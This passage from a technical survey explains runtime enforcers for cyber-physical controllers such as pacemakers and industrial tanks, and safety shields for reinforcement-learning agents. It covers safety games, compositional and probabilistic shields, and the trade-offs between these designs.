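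They tested the approach on a small microblogging application with two privacy rules: the application may use data for marketing only with the user's current consent, and it must delete a user's data within one minute of being asked. The enforcement code added 2 to 12 milliseconds to the requests they compared, which is acceptable for a website but longer than many control ticks.

The code in their appendix appears to contain the kind of error that the paper warns about. It creates events for giving consent and requesting deletion, but none for revoking consent, so the decision component would continue to permit marketing after a user had revoked consent. The paper's audit checklist covers this case by including a check that the connection always reports the events whose omission could hide a violation.

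The checklist also identifies events that are safe to report too often. For example, a false report that the application used someone's data can only make the consent rule stricter. But with several properties, the same false report can be safe for one and dangerous for another. If a pacemaker's enforcers receive a ventricular beat that never happened, they withhold pulses under P4 for longer than necessary, which cannot violate P4. But P5's clock also restarts, so the patient may receive a needed pulse too late.

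For a physical system, an engineer can check the connection in three steps:

- List every way the controlled action can occur, including manual controls and maintenance interfaces, and confirm that each passes through the enforcer.
- Trigger each action and confirm that the enforcer receives the right event in the right tick. A sensor pulse shorter than a tick may disappear unless the hardware stores it.
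- Make the enforcer add and remove each signal, and measure what the actuator does.

The event must also contain the information needed to detect the danger. Roop mentions an attack in which a pacemaker delivers a deadly shock. In P1 to P5, a pulse is either present or absent, so enforcing them cannot prevent a correctly timed pulse with a dangerous voltage.

### Several controllers in one plant

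Lanotte and colleagues place one enforcer on the network connection of each controller. The enforcers have no internet or USB access, and nobody may reconfigure them while they run. They can correct commands and messages between controllers, but Lanotte and colleagues assume that the sensors and their signals are genuine.

In each scan cycle, a controller reads its sensors, communicates with other controllers, and sends its commands. If it violates its property, the enforcer suppresses its incorrect actions until the end of the cycle and then inserts a safe sequence of actions. Because that sequence takes extra time, controllers in the model must finish in less than half of their maximum cycle time. Lanotte and colleagues note that designers can relax this limit with fast FPGA enforcers.

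They prove that each enforcer is sound and transparent and that every scan cycle ends after finitely many actions. The enforcer introduces no deadlock if the property and the controller allow the same waiting time at the start of a cycle. These results hold when the controller runs alongside any network of other controllers, because each enforcer depends only on the actions of its own controller.

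Enforcing a property on each controller does not guarantee that the whole plant is safe. In one test, malware stopped the controller of tank 1 from closing the valve that feeds tank 2. Tank 2 overflowed, even though all three controllers satisfied their enforced properties and the controller of tank 2 kept sending requests to close the valve. Lanotte and colleagues fixed this by adding a property that requires the first controller to close the valve in the same cycle in which it receives a request to do so. A designer therefore has to show that the local properties together imply that the plant is safe.

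The theorem also doesn't cover combining separate enforcers for several properties of one controller. For that, Lanotte and colleagues build a product, which takes O(|P| · mᵏ⁺¹) time, where |P| is the number of possible actions, m is the size of the combined property, and k is the number of times that property joins two properties with "and".

The enforcers ran on three FPGA boards. Enforcers for properties that covered 1,000 scan cycles used 5% of a board's resources, and those for properties that covered 10,000 cycles used 13%. The enforcers use separate states for successive cycles, although a 14-bit counter could count to 10,000.

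Lanotte and colleagues criticize smart input/output modules because each module needs every signal that its policy mentions, and some of those signals may belong to another controller. They attribute this to the modules editing both inputs and outputs. The policy itself is a likelier cause, since an enforcer that edits only outputs would also need another controller's signals if its property mentioned them.

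Fetching a remote signal also takes time. Lanotte and colleagues give a latency of 100 microseconds for their network. In the illustrative hardware budget, one message would raise the total from 800 to 900 microseconds, which still fits within the 950-microsecond tick. A request and a reply would raise it to 1,000 microseconds and miss the deadline.

### Replacing an enforcer while the system runs

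Some systems need different rules in different situations. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (2021) presents a manager that switches between controllers to keep a system safe. The designers must know all operating modes in advance. It also remains an open problem whether an old manager can work with a new one after someone adds policies. Baird and colleagues later applied runtime interchange to enforcers, but used it to simulate attacks on drones.

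Replacing a protective enforcer is also a problem because the new enforcer starts without the old one's state. Suppose an engineer replaces the enforcer for P4 one tick after a ventricular pulse. The new automaton starts in the location where no ventricular event has occurred, so it permits another pulse immediately. The new enforcer has to receive the old clock value or observe the signals until it reaches the correct state, and the old enforcer must keep control until then.

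An update mechanism could also let attackers in, so Lanotte and colleagues prohibit reconfiguration during operation. If the operating modes are known, a designer can avoid replacing enforcers by installing them all in advance, keeping all their states up to date, and switching only which ones may edit signals.

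## How enforcers compare with shields for learning agents

The enforcers described so far guard programs that engineers wrote, which behave the same way until someone changes them. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by trial and error. In each step it chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent uses these to gradually form a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn high rewards. It has to try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects, so some of its choices will be bad. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that even a trained agent is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

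A shield is an enforcer that corrects or restricts the actions of a learning agent or an ordinary controller. Unlike a bidirectional enforcer, it does not change inputs. Shields for learning agents also use a model of the environment to rule out actions that would cause harm later.

### Correcting a controller's outputs

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields for reactive systems in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their shield reads the inputs and the controller's outputs at every tick and changes outputs that would violate a safety property.

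After an error, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the controller's outputs for at most k consecutive ticks. Suppose a machine sorts parcels with two outputs, L and R, which push a parcel left or right. Each parcel takes three ticks, and the property requires exactly one output per tick, the same one in all three. In the first tick, the controller emits neither, so the shield picks L. If the controller then emits R twice, the shield must replace both with L, because the parcel is already moving left. The controller regains control with the next parcel, so k = 3 is enough.

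The loop of Pinisetty and colleagues could make the same edits, but it has no such limit. If the machine had to keep its first direction for the whole run, their enforcer might replace R with L forever. That property would have no k-stabilizing shield for any k.

If the controller makes a second error within the k ticks, the shield enters a fail-safe mode. It then guarantees only the property and, according to Pinisetty and colleagues, may ignore the controller's outputs altogether. Their enforcer has no such mode, because that would violate strong transparency.

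### Before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one.

A pre-shield leaves the decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of some common algorithms do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but the designer has to specify which action replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action from which the agent expects the most reward.

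### Solving the safety game

To find the safe actions, the designer models the agent and its environment as the players of a game. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the two choices determine the next state. The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a solution that works backward:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
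2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The agent can stay in the unmarked states forever, so the shield permits exactly those actions that keep it there. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

For example, suppose a car drives toward a wall and must stay at least 1 cell from it. In each tick, the car can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and then it moves forward by its new speed. The table lists the distances that the algorithm marks for each speed.

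| Speed | Marked in round 1 | Marked in round 2 | Marked in round 3 | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |

At speed 3 the car needs 3 cells to stop, because it moves 2 cells after braking once and 1 more after braking again. At a distance of 3 it will therefore hit the wall whatever it does, while at a distance of 4 it can stop with 1 cell to spare. The shield permits only braking at speed 3 and a distance of 6, because keeping the speed would take the car to a distance of 3.

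The environment makes no choices in this version. If ice can carry the car one extra cell whenever it moves, the algorithm has to allow for this happening every time, and the smallest safe distance at speed 3 rises from 4 to 6.

The model can omit anything that does not affect safety, such as the car's destination, and is often much smaller as a result. What it includes must still be correct. If the real brakes are weaker than the modeled ones, the shield will permit actions that lead to a crash. The designer also has to translate the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake there makes the shield look up the wrong actions.

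### Why a rule about distance is not enough

A synchronous enforcer treats the program as a black box and uses only the property. Suppose the property is "the measured distance is at least 1", and the car is moving at speed 3 at a distance of 3 from the wall. The car brakes and reaches a distance of 1, which satisfies the property. It brakes again but hits the wall. The sensor reports 0, and a bidirectional enforcer changes this reading to 1 before passing it on. Every released event satisfies the property, even though the car has crashed.

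Pruning the automaton doesn't prevent this. The property doesn't describe motion, so the pruning algorithm allows any reading to follow any command. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. They say that many enforcement methods in the literature change a system's behavior only when the observed sequence is about to violate the property, which can be too late for a learning agent.

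The remedy is to write the stopping distance into the property. Let d be the distance and v the speed at the start of a tick, and let v′ be the speed after the command. The car moves v′ cells in this tick and, if it brakes from then on, another (v′ − 1) + … + 1 cells. The property should therefore require

d ≥ 1 + v′(v′ + 1)/2.

At speed 3, this gives the following permitted commands:

| Distance | Brake (needs 4) | Keep speed (needs 7) | Accelerate (needs 11) |
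|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 7 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 11 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

These are the same commands that the game permits. If the car starts in a safe state, braking is always acceptable, so the enforcer always has a command it can choose. The designer must also forbid the enforcer to edit d and v. Otherwise it could change a distance of 3 to 4 and approve a command that is unsafe at the actual distance.

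This enforcer also uses a model, but the designer wrote it into the formula by hand. That is practical for one car and one wall. With several moving vehicles, solving the game by computer is safer than deriving a formula.

### Three conditions for existence

Whether an enforcer or a shield exists depends on what it may change and on who moves first. In each case, the designer looks for a set W of non-violating states that contains the initial state and in which every state meets a condition.

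| Device | Order within a step | Condition in every state of W |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional enforcer | Choose input x, then output y | Some x and some y lead to a state in W |
| Output-only shield for a controller | Receive x, then choose y | For every x, some y leads to a state in W |
| Shield for a learning agent | Choose action a, then the environment responds with e | Some a leads to a state in W for every e |

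Each condition is stricter than the one above it. Property S1 meets the first but not the second, because only a bidirectional enforcer can correct an input that contains both A and B.

A different property separates the last two conditions. Suppose a lamp must be on in exactly the ticks when a switch is on. A controller's shield reads the switch first and sets the lamp to match. A learning agent that must set the lamp before the switch moves has no safe action, since the environment can always put the switch in the opposite position.

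Designers can often make a shield possible by assuming that the environment never sends certain inputs. For example, if A and B never occur together, an output-only shield can enforce S1, but the guarantee no longer holds if a broken sensor reports both.

| | Bidirectional enforcer | Shield for a controller | Shield for a learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may change | Inputs and outputs | Outputs | Actions |
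| Model of the environment | Not needed | Not needed, but assumptions about inputs can help | Needed |
| Choice of correction | Any allowed value, often the nearest | An output that keeps the deviation short | The agent's choice, or a fallback that the designer specifies |
| After an error | Corrects the event and passes the next acceptable one | Returns control within k ticks, unless a second error triggers fail-safe mode | Continues from the state the environment is in |
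| If no option is safe | Pruning rules this out in advance | The game rules this out if the assumptions hold | In one tool, permits the actions with the lowest risk |

Pranger and Könighofer describe the tool in the last cell. Its fallback lets the agent keep acting in a dangerous state but doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Effects on learning

A post-shield can confuse an agent about which actions earn rewards. If the agent chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, a reward for staying on the road may teach the agent to accelerate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield executed.

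This remedy does not solve the problem of edited inputs. An agent that receives a distance of 1 after a crash learns from a false observation and may come to treat the state before the crash as harmless. An enforcer should therefore leave measurements unchanged during training.

Enforcers with clocks or other memory can also mislead an agent. In a pacemaker, an enforcer for P4 might remove a pulse in one tick and release an identical one in the next. This difference looks random to an agent that doesn't observe the clock. Adding the enforcer's state to the agent's observations solves this. An algorithm guaranteed to converge without a shield keeps that guarantee if the shield's rules do not change during training.

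Shields can speed up learning. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to deliver packages with a drone that a second drone might try to hit. The shield assumed worst-case behavior from the second drone. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, and it never violated safety. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward but collided many times while learning to avoid the other drone.

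A shield that is too strict can instead reduce the agent's reward. In a second demonstration, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5%. The designers computed the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps and tested limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on that risk. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent learned faster and received more reward than without a shield. With a limit of 0, it had to fly around a building and received less reward.

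### Intersecting the shields of several properties

When each property has its own shield, the simplest way to combine them is to allow only the actions that every shield allows, which is like running enforcers in parallel. With pre-shields, the agent then chooses among those actions. Combining shields this way avoids conflicts in which one post-shield overwrites another's correction.

Looking ahead for each property separately can still lead to dead ends, as with the two drones and the virtual fence. Suppose a railway crossing covers the three cells next to the wall, and the car may not stand still on it. When the car is at distance 4 and speed 1, the wall shield permits it to drive on because it can still stop in time, and the crossing shield permits it because the car can keep moving. The car continues at speed 1 until it reaches distance 1, where the wall shield permits only stopping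 and the crossing shield forbids it.

A single game for both properties would have marked all three of these states and stopped the car at a distance of 4.

The third existence condition makes one part of the combination easier. A parallel scheme for bidirectional enforcers can accept an input for which the properties require different outputs. This cannot happen with shields for learning agents, because they do not choose inputs and each permits complete actions.

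### Splitting one shield by region

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, combine shields for a different purpose. They have a single specification and divide the environment into regions so that they can compute a smaller shield for each. Because their agents cannot observe the exact state, the shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, if a car at speed 3 might be 4 or 7 cells from a wall, the shield permits only braking.

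The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, so smaller regions help. At run time, each region's shield handles the possible states in its region, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields permit.

Their theorem proves that no permitted action leads to a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action always exists. Each regional model ends at the states just across its border, and the shield checks only whether those states are forbidden. Suppose the road has a border between distances 4 and 3, and the car is at distance 6 with speed 3. The far region's shield could permit the car to keep its speed, because the next state, at distance 3, is not a crash. The near region's shield would then find no safe action. The method permits regions to overlap, and an overlap of at least the stopping distance would avoid this problem.

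Carr and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of grid world with five learning algorithms. The table compares how long it takes to compute one central shield with how long it takes to compute the regional shields.

| Environment | States in full model | Time for central shield (s) | States in regional model | Time for regional shields (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, smallest | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
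| Obstacle, second largest | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, largest | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 |

They report that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but the listed sizes support a smaller gain. The largest full model with a known size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest model for which the central method finished.

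Unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterward, while agents with regional or central shields had none. During learning, 75% of runs with regional shields reached their goal, compared with 90% with a central shield and 25% with no shield. After learning, the rate was 95% with either kind of shield. Agents with regional shields therefore learned somewhat more slowly than those with a central shield but performed equally well afterward. Because every region enforced the same specification, the experiment does not test whether shields for different properties are compatible.

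### Goals without a deadline

Synchronous enforcers handle only safety properties, so they cannot enforce a requirement such as "the robot keeps returning to the charging station". No finite run violates this requirement, because the robot could always return later. It is one of the omega-regular properties, a large class of properties of infinite runs that also includes safety properties.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce such properties by changing the probabilities with which a trained agent chooses its actions. They first compute a template with three kinds of rules:

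- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It must eventually stop taking certain other actions.
- If it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep taking one of the helpful actions available there.

The shield gives unsafe actions a probability of 0. For a helpful action, it adds γ·n to the agent's probability, where n is the number of visits since the agent last took one of these actions, and γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1 and removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

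Suppose a robot stays at work with probability 0.9 and heads for the charger with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the charger's value rises to 0.6 after five visits without charging, and rescaling gives a probability of 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. With θ = 0.05, the shield rules out staying after 170 such visits, when the probability of staying has fallen to 0.9/18 = 0.05. With γ = 1, it does so after 17. An operator can change γ during the run, for example when the battery is low.

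Templates also allow objectives to be added during operation. An algorithm merges the templates into one conflict-free template, and the guarantee carries over if the system is in a state from which it can meet all the objectives together. This is the same compatibility requirement, checked when the update happens. Adding a safety rule can leave the system outside those states, but a robot that can retrace its path can usually still reach a newly added destination.

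Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 random grids between 5 and 13 cells wide, running a robot for 100,000 steps on each. They could not obtain the closest existing tools, so they compared the method with a simple scheme of their own that made the robot's choices more random. At similar rewards, the template shield brought the robot to its target region much more often than this scheme did. Raising γ increased the visits further but lowered the reward, especially when the target was far from the rewarding cells. The experiments did not compare merged templates with separate shields.

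### Limits on risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe, and the designer can only limit the probability of harm. Many probabilistic shields permit an action if the agent can still keep the risk low afterward, without counting risks it has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent may take a risky action once without exceeding a limit of 0.1 on the probability of harm over four steps. The shield permits the action in every step, so the agent can take it repeatedly and exceed the limit.

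Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and let every safe agent act without interference.

Their proof uses a small example. Suppose the wind takes a drone to one of two landing sites, each with probability 0.5. At either site, a slow landing is safe and a fast one always causes a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. An agent that lands fast at both sites always crashes, so the shield must forbid fast landings at one of them. But an agent that lands fast only at that site crashes with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, and the shield still interferes with it. The shield observes only one flight, so it has no information about what the agent would have done at the other site.

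The example also shows a danger in combining shields. One shield may permit fast landings only on the left and another only on the right. Each shield alone keeps the risk within the limit, but a system that accepts an action when either shield permits it allows a crash every time. Requiring both shields to permit an action is safe here. But when the shields enforce different properties, the risks still add up. If ten properties each have a risk limit of 1%, the probability of violating at least one can be as high as 10%.

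Heck and colleagues build shields that start by allowing only the safest actions and add others as long as the total risk stays within a set limit. They tested the shields in four environments with three kinds of agent and three limits. The table gives the results for the smaller drone environment, a reward-seeking agent and a limit of 0.2. Without a shield, this agent reached a bad state with probability 0.240.

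| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Agent's actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Permits only the safest actions | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Limits the risk added by each action | 0.240 | 100% |
| New shield, built during operation | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from earlier logs | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| New shield from logs, ignoring history | 0.054 | 23.9% |

The shield that judged each action separately had no effect, and the agent exceeded the limit. The new shields that took history into account kept the agent within the limit and still permitted far more actions than the strictest shield. But for an agent choosing actions at random in the same environment, the shield built from logs permitted no more actions than the strictest shield.

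Keeping the history takes time and memory. In this environment, the strictest shield answered 2,700 queries per second, including the simulation, and needed less than 2 megabytes of extra memory. The shield built during operation answered about 700 and needed 432 megabytes. At 1.4 milliseconds per query, it could guide a delivery drone but would be too slow for a controller with a 1-millisecond tick. It also has to wait until an episode ends before permitting new actions, because updating it after every step can break the guarantee.

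### Choosing between them

A synchronous enforcer is the better choice when the property concerns the signals themselves, such as which pulses may coincide or how many ticks must separate them. It needs no model of the environment for this. But the designer needs a model if harm can become unavoidable several ticks before it happens. When the model is small, the designer can solve the game in advance and give the result to a synchronous enforcer as a property or a table of permitted outputs. The enforcer can then act before harm becomes unavoidable, as a shield does, and still respond quickly. Methods that analyze actions during operation can handle larger environments, but the one that Könighofer and colleagues survey has no worst-case limit on its computation time, so it is suitable only where the agent can safely wait for an answer.

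A pre-shield is usually preferable for an agent that is still learning, if the algorithm accepts one. A post-shield or an enforcer that edits only outputs is easier to install on a finished agent that nobody can modify. In either case, the safety check should use the original measurements. If a reading is impossible, the designer can have the check treat the true value as unknown and permit only actions that are safe for every plausible value, which for the car would usually mean braking.

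For several properties, the safest option is to solve one game that covers them all, unless the game is too large to solve. In that case the designer can intersect separate shields, but has to show that they always leave a common action. A requirement without a deadline calls for a template shield if the system can tolerate an uncertain wait. Otherwise the designer should add a deadline, which may let an ordinary shield or enforcer handle the requirement.
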